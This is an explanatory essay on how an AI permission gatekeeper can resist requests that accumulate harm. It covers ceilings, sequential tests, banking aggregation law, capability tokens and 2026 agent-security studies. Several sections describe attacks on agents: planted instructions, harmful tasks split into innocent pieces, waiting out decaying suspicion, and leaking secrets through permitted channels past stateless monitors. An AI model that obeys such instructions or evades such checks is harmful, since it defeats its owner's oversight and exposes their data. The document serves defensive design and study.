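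In Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution, the man has a vague project of living a life fairly free of pain. Writing a good book is a similar project, since it takes many hours but no particular hour is essential. Such projects require someone to act on them often enough, and permit him to do so even when something else would be slightly better at that moment. A man who goes to 1,000 has acted irrationally over the whole series, although perhaps no single step was irrational. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (the sorites is the puzzle about how many grains make a heap), Elson replies that their argument doesn't extend to most vague projects and fails for the self-torturer too.

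In one of Tenenbaum and Raffman's variations, the self-torturer has amnesia, so he forgets every earlier step and has no reason to expect further ones. He ends up in the same agony, but each of his choices seems reasonable given what he knew. Likewise, each approval by an AI gatekeeper with no record of earlier sessions can seem reasonable even if the total is harmful. The fault then lies more with whoever deployed it without that record than with its reasoning.

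### Comparing with the start

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't explain how to decide at any particular step. He thinks the self-torturer makes the same mistake as Schelling's child at the water's edge, comparing each step only with the one before. White says the self-torturer should take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset, even if he never made a plan.

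White borrows a method for finding the stopping point from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The man should stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If neighbouring settings are too close to compare, he can compare every fiftieth setting instead. If he finds that 300 is better than all the lower ones he compared, but 350 is clearly worse than one of them, he should stop at 300.

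A gatekeeper can do the same with the sales figures. Town totals by age group may look much like plain town totals, but instead of comparing each request with the last, the gatekeeper can compare individual purchases with the regional totals it first approved. If the owner would never have agreed at the start to give access to individual purchases, the gatekeeper should stop approving requests before they reach that level of detail.

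White's rule has an exception for relevant changes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. For example, if the supplier of survey data passes verification, the gatekeeper should reconsider the payments. The fact that it has already granted four does not count as such a change.

### Why fix the line beforehand?

Quinn answered that the man should choose a stopping point at the start and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman defended this by appealing to regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that someone who changes his plan whenever he would prefer one more step will probably keep changing it until he reaches a result he can't accept.

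Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a man who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has done nothing irrational, because he has more money and feels no extra pain. White adds that plans can't be the whole explanation, because a man who went to 1,000 without ever making a plan would also be irrational.

These are good objections to a theory of rationality, but they matter less for a gatekeeper. The man controls every step himself, so he can move to 26 and then stop. A gatekeeper deals with requesters who can see that the line has moved and will use the same argument for 27. It also applies rules that belong to the owner. The owner can decide to allow 26, but the gatekeeper has no authority to do so just because it finds the difference small.

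The owner can also choose the line before anyone is pressing for an answer and leave a margin for mistakes, as in the decision to stop after eight grants. When every grant carries the same risk, a line like this may be the only way to stop, because no later grant will look worse than the first. The owner has to decide how much total risk is acceptable and work out how many grants that allows. This line is called a ceiling, a total or combination that must never be reached.

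Budolfson doubts that the self-torturer could choose a sensible stopping point in advance, since he can't know what years of pain and wealth would be like. Budolfson's advice is to keep going until one can tell that the best point has passed, then stop. That is reasonable when going slightly too far does little harm. In the *n*² example, a gatekeeper that notices its mistake after the fourth grant has lost only 2. With the threshold, it has already lost 100 by the time it sees any sign of having gone too far. The owner should therefore set a ceiling in advance for harms that are sudden or irreversible, and can give the gatekeeper more freedom to learn from experience with other harms.

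### "But this request is no worse than the last one"

A requester that reaches a ceiling can complain that the gatekeeper has just granted an identical request. The fifth payment of $450 is the same as the other four. The gatekeeper can admit this and still refuse, because it is judging the total after the payment, and that total is higher. In the *n*² example, the first request adds 1 of harm and the fourth, though identical, adds 7.

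The complaint is harder to answer when the limit is partly arbitrary, since 26 might have worked as well as 25. But the same complaint would apply to any limit, even 900, and a gatekeeper that accepted it every time would have no limit at all. Any limit involves some arbitrariness, which usually does little harm. In the table above, for example, stopping after two grants gives the same net benefit as stopping after three.

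The refusal also doesn't mean the request was bad, since the gatekeeper might well have granted it if it had come first. If the requester gives something back, such as write access it no longer needs, *S* becomes smaller and the answer may change.

Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which the result is bad if enough people perform some act, but it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does. Ten agents could each ask for one permission, and each could truthfully say that its own request was harmless. The gatekeeper can't use this defence, because it decides all ten requests.

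### Treating an answer as a policy

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them, since Claude usually can't verify who is writing. The constitution adds that thinking about policies rather than single choices can also help when a user tries to split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

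A gatekeeper whose record is missing or incomplete can still ask what would happen if it gave the same answer every time this request arrived. If it pays $450 to an unverified supplier because the sum is small, it will also pay the fifth such request and the fiftieth.

Granting requests at random is still a poor substitute for keeping a record. Suppose the gatekeeper in the *n*² example expects ten identical requests but can't remember how many it has granted. Granting all ten gives a net loss of 50, and refusing them all gives 0. Its best policy is to grant each request with probability 2/9, which yields about 4.4 on average. A gatekeeper that counts its grants gets 6. The random policy also fails if the requester can repeat a refused request until it is granted.

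### What about long honest tasks?

The obvious objection is that long honest tasks look like salami tactics. A useful agent may need hundreds of permissions, and a gatekeeper that grew stricter with each one would stop it halfway through, even if it had done nothing wrong, like the marketing agent that needs a fifth survey.

Part of the answer is that the gatekeeper tests how close the owner is to a forbidden state, which has little to do with the number of requests. Reading 300 public web pages for the market report brings an agent no closer to paying the supplier more than $2,000 or sending customer records outside the firm, so the gatekeeper has no reason to treat the 300th page differently. An honest task fails the test only when it approaches something the owner has forbidden, which would do harm even if the task is honest.

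Some evidence suggests that such checks need not block much honest work. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent carried out the unsafe action fell from 43.3 to 5 per cent, while the completion of legitimate tasks fell only slightly. Their benchmark used workflows in email, documents and procurement, so blocking might disrupt longer tasks more.

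An honest requester can also reveal the total, which a hostile one would rather avoid doing. If the marketing agent says at the start that it needs five surveys for $2,250, the owner can verify the supplier or raise the limit before any work depends on it. But agents often don't know at the start what they will need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests giving an agent limited access to explore first, since choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out. The agent then looks for an adequate plan within the access it already has, and asks separately for any more. The request should explain what the extra access would allow and whether a less intrusive option exists.

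The paper also recommends reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related operations into one clearly defined request. A legitimate task of 200 steps might then need only a few decisions, each about a total the owner can understand.

The gatekeeper will still refuse some honest work. A requester's past behaviour may help it decide whether to ask the owner for an exception, but even a good record shouldn't let the gatekeeper exceed a ceiling without the owner's consent.

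## What does a history of requests reveal, and how far should it reach?

A gatekeeper needs to know what earlier requests add up to before it can judge the next one. Earlier requests can also suggest what the requester is trying to do. A marketing agent that asks for customer records, then for write access to a folder, then to give an outsider access to that folder could be finishing a report or preparing to copy the database. No single request settles the question, but each can make one explanation slightly more likely.

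### How weak signs add up

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a request suggests a hidden purpose. It is the probability that a requester with a hidden purpose would make the request, divided by the probability that an honest one would. After each request, the gatekeeper multiplies its odds that the requester has a hidden purpose by this ratio. Suppose one requester in 1,000 has a hidden purpose, so the starting odds are 1 to 999, and such a requester is three times as likely as an honest one to make each request. After *n* requests, the odds are 3^*n* to 999. After five requests they are 243 to 999, a probability of about 20 per cent, and after seven they are 2,187 to 999, or about 69 per cent.

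| Requests | If 1 requester in 10,000 has a hidden purpose | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 21% |
| 5 | 2% | 20% | 71% |
| 7 | 18% | 69% | 96% |
| 9 | 66% | 95% | 99.5% |

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a rule for when to stop collecting evidence of this kind. In his sequential test, the tester multiplies the ratios together as observations arrive and stops when the product crosses one of two boundaries. If the tester accepts a probability α of a false alarm and β of a miss, the upper boundary is about (1 − β)/α and the lower one about β/(1 − α).

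Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of the requests from a requester with a hidden purpose involve customer records, compared with 20 per cent from an honest one. Each request for records then multiplies the product by 3, and each other request halves it. If the gatekeeper accepts 1 per cent false alarms and 5 per cent misses, the boundaries are 95 and about 0.05. Five requests for records in a row cross the upper boundary, and five other requests in a row cross the lower. At these rates, the test takes an average of about 11 requests to reach a decision about a requester with a hidden purpose, and about nine for an honest one.

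With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, this test would flag about ten honest people among 1,000 requesters, along with the single one who has a hidden purpose. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely rather than to punish anyone.

Wald's test also assumes that the requester's purpose never changes, but an honest agent might read planted instructions just before its 41st request. If its first 40 requests had nothing to do with customer records and the gatekeeper had kept multiplying, the product would be about one in a trillion. It would then take 26 requests for records just to bring the product back to its starting value.

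E. S. Page, studying factory inspection, published a remedy in 1954. His cumulative sum adds the logarithms of the ratios and returns to zero whenever it would go negative. This is the same as never letting the product fall below 1, so a requester can't build up credit through good behaviour. After any number of ordinary requests, five requests for records in a row raise the alarm, and one ordinary request among them delays it by only one request.

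The drawback is that even an honest requester will eventually set off the alarm if it stays long enough. With a threshold of 95, the theory guarantees only that false alarms are at least 95 requests apart on average, and an AI agent might make that many requests in an afternoon. Raising the threshold to 10,000 makes the guaranteed gap about a hundred times longer, and only nine requests for records in a row are still enough to set off the alarm.

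### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each request is independent of the others once the requester's purpose is known. Real requests usually come in groups because one task produces many. If the first request for customer records makes the next six inevitable, all seven provide no more evidence than the first alone, and the probability of a hidden purpose is 0.3 per cent, not 69 per cent.

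The error can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose one honest requester in ten has a task that needs customer records at every step, while the others rarely need them, so that the average for honest requesters is still 20 per cent. At least 10 per cent of honest requesters will then make seven requests for records in a row. A requester with a hidden purpose that asks for records 60 per cent of the time, independently at each step, will do so only 2.8 per cent of the time. The run is therefore evidence of honesty, even though a requester with a hidden purpose is three times as likely as the average honest one to ask for records at any single step.

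The base rate matters just as much. After seven requests, the probability that a requester has a hidden purpose is 18 per cent if one requester in 10,000 has one, and 96 per cent if one in 100 does (see table). Few firms could say which base rate is closer to the true one for their own agents. The ratios are also guesses, and a hostile requester that knows which requests look suspicious will try to avoid them.

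A limit on the total doesn't depend on any of these numbers. The fifth payment of $450 brings the supplier's total to $2,250 whether or not the marketing agent is honest, so the gatekeeper refuses it without having to judge the agent's honesty. Evidence about purpose is more useful below the limit, where the gatekeeper can use it to choose which requesters to examine or when to consult the owner.

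### What can the gatekeeper ask?

The gatekeeper can ask what the request is for instead of inferring it. It can also ask what the whole plan is and what the requester will still need afterwards.

A stated purpose is weak evidence unless the gatekeeper can check it. A dishonest requester will say "the market report" as readily as an honest one, so the likelihood ratio of that answer is close to 1. The answer counts for more if the gatekeeper can confirm it, for instance by asking the head of marketing. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, apply a strict version of this idea in LoopHarness, their system for supervising an agent over many runs. LoopHarness rejects any task presented as more trusted than its source justifies. Saying that the security team approved a task therefore doesn't help if the task came from a public message feed.

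Even an unchecked purpose can help the gatekeeper narrow the grant. If the report covers one region, the agent needs only that region's records.

A full plan is more useful, because the gatekeeper can approve its total. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets security rules for electronic payments, a payer can approve a batch of online payments at once, and the approval is tied to the batch's total and the named payees. Changing the amount or a payee invalidates the approval. A payer can also approve a series of identical payments to one payee when the series begins, and the provider may then let the later ones through without asking again.

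A gatekeeper could treat the marketing agent's plan for four surveys in the same way. If the agent later asks for a fifth, the approval doesn't cover it, and the agent should explain what changed. The request doesn't prove that the agent lied, since the task may have grown. The gatekeeper shouldn't let any requester exceed a ceiling, however convincing its explanation.

### Whose requests belong together?

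A requester can divide its requests among several accounts or sub-agents (agents it starts to do part of its work). Each may stay below a limit that their combined requests exceed. This can happen innocently, because splitting up work is one of the main reasons to use sub-agents.

The American rule on cash reports deals with this by adding up transactions made "by or on behalf of" the same person, according to eCFR's *Aggregation*, which gives the online text of the rule as of August 2026. If three couriers each deposit $4,000 for the same customer on the same day, and the bank knows this, it must report $12,000. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper should add a sub-agent's requests to those of the agent that started it, and both may have to share one permission budget.

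The rule applies only to connections that the bank knows about. Under the corresponding rule for casinos, reproduced in FindLaw's *Aggregation*, a casino is treated as knowing about the transactions if any employee knows about them through the job, including from examining its books, logs or computer records. An AI gatekeeper can search a whole log in seconds, so its owner could reasonably hold it to a stricter standard by treating everything in the log as known to it.

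European payment law uses a narrower count. Payment providers must normally carry out strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of three factors: something the payer knows (such as a PIN), something the payer has (such as a card) and something the payer is (such as a fingerprint). They may skip this for small payments, up to a cumulative limit.

| | Largest single payment | Limit on the amount since the last authentication | Limit on the number since the last authentication |
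|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless payments in shops (Article 11) | €50 | €150 | Five in a row |
| Online and other remote payments (Article 16) | €30 | €100 | Five in a row |

The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains in *Contactless payments at point of sale* that a provider needs to apply only one of the two cumulative limits, either on the number of payments or on the total spent. A shopper can therefore spend €250 in five taps without authentication if the provider limits only the number, or make fifteen payments of €10 if it limits only the total. A gatekeeper that needs to control both the number and the amount should apply both limits.

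The counters also apply per payment instrument rather than per person. In *Application of the low-value contactless exemption*, the EBA says that a plastic card and the same card stored on a phone have separate counters, even if both draw on one account. Someone with a card, a phone and a watch could therefore spend €150 on each, or €450 in total, before having to authenticate.

The industry participant who put the question to the EBA gave a good reason for counting in this way. If all the devices shared a counter, authenticating on a phone would also reset it for a stolen card, and a thief could keep spending for as long as the owner kept using the phone. This is a reason to avoid a shared reset, but a gatekeeper could still keep a shared total of payments from every device while requiring separate authentication for each device.

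The gatekeeper can often avoid the question of identity by tying the total to whatever the rule protects. The market-report firm's limit is $2,000 per unverified supplier, so the gatekeeper can count all payments to that supplier without working out which agents are connected. For customer records, it can keep a total for each outside recipient and combine recipients who are likely to share what they receive. One supplier might still send invoices under two names, but a firm can usually check its suppliers more thoroughly than its agents' motives.

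A gatekeeper should apply suspicion more narrowly than totals. If the sales department has paid the supplier $1,600, the marketing department can't spend another $450 there, even if both are innocent. But if a sales agent was caught looking for passwords, that is little reason to suspect a marketing agent that uses the same supplier. A gatekeeper that suspected every agent with a shared supplier would soon distrust most of the firm.

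### Several gatekeepers

An owner may also use several gatekeepers, such as one for data and another for money, or several copies of the same one. A requester refused by one may then ask another. FinCEN (2012) treats someone who hands cash to a bank's agent as dealing directly with the bank. Likewise, requests to any of the owner's gatekeepers are requests to the owner and belong in one shared record.

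The gatekeepers also have to check and update that record in a single step. Suppose the supplier has received $1,350 and two gatekeepers each consider a payment of $450 at the same moment. Both calculate a new total of $1,800 and approve, and the supplier ends up with $2,250.

A shared record can be hard to build. The participant who wrote to the EBA argued that no widespread system could track contactless payments across several devices, online and offline terminals, and different currencies, and that creating one would mean replacing most cards and terminals. A single firm's gatekeepers are much easier to connect. If a gatekeeper has to work offline, the owner can give it a fixed share of the limit in advance.

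The record should include refusals as well as grants, though for a different purpose. The EBA says in another answer that the contactless counters include only executed payments, which makes sense because a refused payment adds nothing to the total spent. A refused request can still be evidence of what the requester wants. It also shows the next gatekeeper that someone has already considered the request. This matters because a gatekeeper that makes mistakes may eventually grant a request that is repeated often enough. LoopHarness does not readmit a rejected task unless someone has authorised it after the rejection.

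### How far back should the total go?

Under the American rule's one-day period, deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day. Any fixed period like this can split deposits made close together. Someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday afternoon and $9,000 on Tuesday morning triggers no report, although the deposits are less than a day apart.

A separate law covers people who deliberately exploit this. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids causing or trying to cause a bank to miss a required report "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists a penalty of up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

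The two laws complement each other. The bank calculates a total mechanically, without judging the customer's motives, while investigators and courts, who have more time and evidence, judge purpose. The offence is defined by the purpose of avoiding the report, so it applies wherever the money came from. An owner could similarly forbid requesters to split a request to avoid review, even if the request is legitimate.

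A rolling period, such as the last 24 hours, has no fixed reset time, but a patient requester can still collect the full limit every day. The right length depends on how long the harm lasts. A spending limit can reset each month if the owner is concerned about the monthly budget. The limit for an unverified supplier should run until the firm verifies the supplier, because a month without verification doesn't make it more trustworthy. Records that an outsider has read should count toward the total for as long as they are sensitive.

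The European rule resets its counters after an event instead of on a date. A payer who has made five small payments can clear the counter immediately by authenticating, but not by waiting a week. This approach suits a gatekeeper well if the event addresses the concern behind the limit. The main risk of small payments is that a thief has the card, and authentication shows that this isn't the case. Authentication would be a poor reason to reset a total of disclosed customer records, because the owner's concern there is about the recipient.

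These limits were still in force in late 2026. Under the planned Payment Services Regulation, new technical standards will replace the current ones and adjust the exemptions, according to *PSD3 and PSR*, a guide by the law firm A&L Goodbody. On 2 November, Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU had adopted its position on the new law and that the European Parliament still had to vote.

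Britain has already dropped its fixed cumulative limits on contactless payments. Until 19 March 2026, cardholders had to enter a PIN after £300 or five taps, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. Providers may now skip authentication whenever they reasonably judge a payment to be low risk. Financial Institutions News (2025) reported that 84 per cent of respondents from outside the industry opposed the change in the public consultation, but the regulator expected few firms to change their limits.

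A bank has better grounds than most gatekeepers for replacing a total with a judgement about risk. It sees many payments and later learns which were fraudulent, so it can measure how often fraud occurs. For online payments, the EU regulation lets a provider rely on risk analysis only if its measured fraud rate is low enough, and only up to a maximum amount. A firm with 30 agents and no known incidents has no comparable data.

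### A monitor that starts afresh each time

A gatekeeper that keeps no record between sessions can't tell the fifth $450 payment from the first. Wu and colleagues prove a more general result about agents that work across many runs, where a monitor checks each run but keeps no safety record of its own between runs.

One analysis compares an honest series of runs with an attack that assembles a forbidden ability from pieces left behind in two or more runs. It assumes that everything the monitor sees over the whole series follows the same probability distribution in both cases. The monitor must then raise the alarm equally often in both. To catch 95 per cent of the attacks, it would have to raise a false alarm in 95 per cent of the honest series, and using a more capable model as the monitor would not help.

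The assumption is strong, and it doesn't follow just from the monitor's lack of memory. A monitor that keeps no record may still see the earlier pieces if the agent's memory brings them into the current run. Where the assumption does hold, storing everything the monitor saw wouldn't help, because the stored histories would also look alike.

Suppose the marketing agent saves a file called report.csv in one run and shares it with the analyst in another. If the monitor has access only to file names, even a complete log of them looks the same whether the file contains sales totals or customer records. The gatekeeper needs evidence from outside that log, such as a record of where the file's contents came from. Wu and colleagues show that a monitor can separate the two cases perfectly if it has outside evidence that always differs between them. The five payments are an easier case because a simple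 log is enough to distinguish five from four.

They also tested LoopHarness, which keeps such records between runs. In 1,000 simulated attacks whose individual actions looked normal, the attack succeeded 88 to 98 per cent of the time against simpler defences and 0.1 per cent against LoopHarness. The agent still completed 97 per cent of the matching legitimate tasks. Each type of attack broke a rule that one part of LoopHarness was built to enforce, so the results show that these parts work as intended but are weaker evidence about attacks nobody planned for.

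### What a long memory costs

A complete record of requests shows what every employee and agent has been working on, and anyone who breaks into it learns where the sensitive data is. Much of the record may also never be useful. American banks filed about 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in 2025, while a 2024 government audit found that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 per cent of such reports (law firm Orrick, 2026, citing a letter by two members of Congress). The volume is high partly because the $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1970. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*, reported in July that Treasury officials might take steps to raise it.

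The gatekeeper can reduce the loss of privacy by keeping only the records it needs to enforce each limit. For the limit on payments to the supplier, it needs a running total and the payments behind it, but not the marketing team's drafts or the team's reasons for choosing that supplier. It can delete the details once the limit no longer applies.

Old suspicion is harder to deal with, because if it fades over time, a patient attacker can wait it out, as Wu and colleagues show. In their test, a suspicious event set a risk score to 0.8, the score fell by 30 per cent after each quiet run, and the gatekeeper blocked risky tasks while the score was at least 0.5. Every attack failed after one quiet run, when the score was 0.56, but 97 per cent succeeded after two, when it was 0.39. If the score had fallen more slowly, the attacker would only have had to wait longer.

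When the score never faded, every attack failed, however long the attacker waited. But in another test of permanent suspicion, the agent didn't fully complete any honest series of tasks. An honest requester that once set off an alarm would remain under suspicion permanently.

LoopHarness limits this problem by making suspicion permanent only after a breach of a definite rule, such as using an authorisation that doesn't apply. A high-stakes task or an uncertain verdict prompts a closer check at the time but doesn't count against later work. Wu and colleagues also recommend letting an authorised person lift a restriction, but only explicitly and only for the matter that person has reviewed. If the marketing agent once used someone else's access token, the gatekeeper could bar it from using tokens until the owner has looked into the incident, while still letting it buy surveys.

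## How does capability-based security stop permissions from piling up?

In most computer systems, a permission lasts until someone withdraws it, so a requester's authority tends to grow. Capability-based security replaces these permissions with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and permit stated operations on it. A gatekeeper can make these tokens narrow and short-lived.

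*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) described the idea for computers that run programs for many people at once. Each computation has a list of capabilities and can use only what is on it. It can start a second computation and grant it some of those capabilities, possibly with fewer powers, such as the right to run a program but not to read its code. It can't grant a power it doesn't have, and it can delete capabilities from the second computation's list.

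The usual alternative to capabilities is an access list. Each resource has a list of who may use it, and the system checks that list when someone asks for access. A capability is more like a key, which lets whoever holds it use the resource. The two methods can record exactly the same permissions, but the choice between them matters when one program acts on behalf of another.

### The confused deputy

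*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example, an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records.

Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

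Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write a user's output in its own directory, but some users might have a good reason to put a file there. It could check for the billing file by name and refuse to write to it, but someone would then have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's when it opened a file, but some programs soon needed more than two options.

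The compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them apart. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't supply one, and so couldn't have the compiler write debugging output there.

A gatekeeper with broad standing powers is the same kind of deputy. Suppose the gatekeeper in the market-report firm can write to every file, including the list of verified suppliers. The marketing agent asks it to save supplier details and gives that list as the destination. If the gatekeeper checks only its own write access, it will add the survey supplier to the list, and the $2,000 limit will no longer apply. If the agent must supply a capability for the destination, the request fails because the agent has none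 for that list.

### How a macaroon works

Attenuation means passing on a capability with fewer powers than one's own. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced an efficient way to do this between online services. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, that must all hold whenever someone uses it. Any holder can add a caveat, which nobody can then remove.

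This uses HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code. In the market-report firm, the customer database would keep a secret key *K* and issue the gatekeeper a broad token. The gatekeeper would narrow the token for the marketing agent, which could narrow it again for a sub-agent that draws charts.

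| Added by | Text added to the token | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Database | A random identifier | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier) |
| Gatekeeper | Operation is "read" | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, caveat) |
| Gatekeeper | Only the northern region's sales, with columns for town and amount | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, caveat) |
| Gatekeeper | Time is before 5 p.m. on Friday | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, caveat) |
| Marketing agent | Only the amount column, before noon today | *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, caveat) |

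Each code is the key for the next one, and the token contains only the latest code along with the text. The sub-agent therefore has *s*₄, but to remove the last caveat it would need *s*₃, which it can't calculate from *s*₄. The database has *K*, so it can recalculate the whole chain, compare the result with the code in the token, and then check the caveats. Adding a later deadline doesn't extend the sub-agent's access, because the noon deadline still applies.

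The marketing agent can still copy what it reads into the shared folder, but the rows now contain no names. That makes a leak less harmful, although a large purchase in a small town might still identify a customer.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the gatekeeper could issue a token that allows adding the analyst to the folder only with a fresh confirmation from the legal department that the analyst has signed a confidentiality agreement.

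### Leases and revocation

Tokens are harder to withdraw than entries on a list, because the holder may have made copies. Birgisson and colleagues mention several ways to handle this, including lists of cancelled tokens and caveats that require recent proof. The simplest is to make the token expire very soon after it is issued. A permission that ends automatically after a set time is called a lease, and the marketing agent's read access is a lease because it ends on Friday.

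A lease also gives the gatekeeper a reason to review the agent's total permissions again. If the agent wants to read sales figures next week, it has to ask again, and the gatekeeper can check what other permissions the agent has received since. This benefit disappears if the gatekeeper renews leases automatically.

Some leases end when the holder uses them. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a system in which an agent with permission to file one report in a software project loses that permission after filing it. When the researchers replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, the system accepted no unsafe action. They haven't yet tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

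### AGENTCAP

Several research groups applied these ideas to AI agents in 2026. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gatekeeper program between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes each tool call and declares the call's purpose, and the program decides whether to issue a signed token for that call.

Their banking policy shows what a token can contain. Permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. As a prerequisite, the agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions, so the agent can't pay an account it found only in an untrusted document. The policy can also list forbidden combinations, and the program won't issue a token that would complete one in the current session.

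Each refusal reduces an agent's trust score by 30 per cent. Three refusals in a row lower the score from the default of 0.8 to 0.27, and the program then revokes all the agent's tokens.

The researchers tested AGENTCAP on 949 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark and 1,054 from the InjecAgent benchmark. Each attack plants instructions meant to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
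|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only tried to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used gaps in the policy, such as an argument that nobody had marked as sensitive. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand for each set of tools, froze them before the tests, and ran each test once. Most of the attacks aimed at a single unauthorised action, so the results are weak evidence about requesters that accumulate authority slowly. In a separate small test, AGENTCAP blocked both forbidden combinations that the researchers tried.

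### Who decides how narrow the token should be?

Writing a narrow token requires knowing what the task needs. In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) tried to automate this. When an employee asks for the salary of the person who leads a project, the firm's identity service compares the question with descriptions of all available permissions. It selects the closest matches, up to a fixed maximum, and writes them into a macaroon.

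The first agent then gives a second agent a copy restricted to project records, and gives a third agent a copy restricted to personnel records. An agent can use a permission only if every agent before it in the chain had it and passed it on.

Adding a restriction to a macaroon took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for a common method in which agents ask a central service for each new token. In simulated chains of up to 25 agents, the total delay with macaroons was about half that of the central-service method.

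Choosing the permissions was harder. Veski and colleagues tested the selection on artificial tasks that each needed at most three of 1,217 possible permissions.

| Maximum number selected | Requests that got everything they needed | Share of granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

Even the setting with a maximum of ten is much better than giving an agent all 1,217. But it still leaves about three unnecessary permissions for every necessary one, and one request in 11 lacks something it needs.

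Sometimes no narrow permission exists. If an employee asks for the average salary on a project and the personnel system has no tool for averages, the agent needs to read individual salaries. CAPMAS then relies on a language model to detect whether the agent looks up the chief executive's salary instead. That check depends on judging the agent's purpose, so it is uncertain, and the macaroon can't guarantee the result.

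### What happens when an agent delegates?

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that hand work to other agents. Each grant specifies a holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may use, and how many more times it may delegate. A sub-agent's grant can't exceed its parent's in any of these respects. Revoking a grant also revokes everything derived from it, so a sub-agent that resumes after the user has cancelled the task can't finish it.

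The researchers built five office tasks, such as summarising a contract, each with one legitimate destination for the data. In one test, they combined each task with three places to plant instructions and three ways of organising the agents, such as a single worker or a chain. This gave 45 attacked runs, each paired with a harmless one. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small, openly downloadable model, data leaked in 38 of the attacked runs when nothing restricted the agents. With DelegateGuard, data leaked in nine, and the agents completed the task in all 45 harmless runs.

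These results depend heavily on the first grant. In a separate scripted test of 45 attacks, none got through when the first grant was as narrow as possible, but 30 did after the researchers added one external destination to it for convenience. The sub-agents' grants were still no broader than their parents', but the parents could already send data outside.

### A recipient who may receive something

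All nine leaks happened in a code-review task, where the agent was allowed to post comments on a code repository and outsiders could read them. Tran-Truong and colleagues proved a limit on monitors that check who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data, through which operation, to which destination and under which chain of grants, but ignore the content and quantity of the data. If such a monitor permits any message to a destination that outsiders can observe, it can't prevent a leak there.

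The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits. If a secret replaces the message's content and everything else stays the same, the monitor can't distinguish the two messages, so it permits the second as well, and an outsider reads the secret.

In the market-report firm, the analyst is authorised to receive drafts. A monitor of this kind treats a page of commentary and a list of 10,000 customers the same if both are labelled "draft". Labels that the agent can't change would let the monitor refuse anything labelled as a customer record, but they wouldn't help if a single label covered both what the analyst should see and what he shouldn't.

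The researchers also tried a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak but blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because some recipients were supposed to receive that information. A gatekeeper therefore needs both kinds of check and a way to decide which disclosures the owner wants.

### Measuring permissions that outlive their use

A requester can have too much authority because its permissions are too broad or because they last too long. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the two separately. At each step of a task, they count the permissions the agent could use but doesn't need for that step, and divide them into permissions it will need later, permissions it has finished with, and permissions it never needs.

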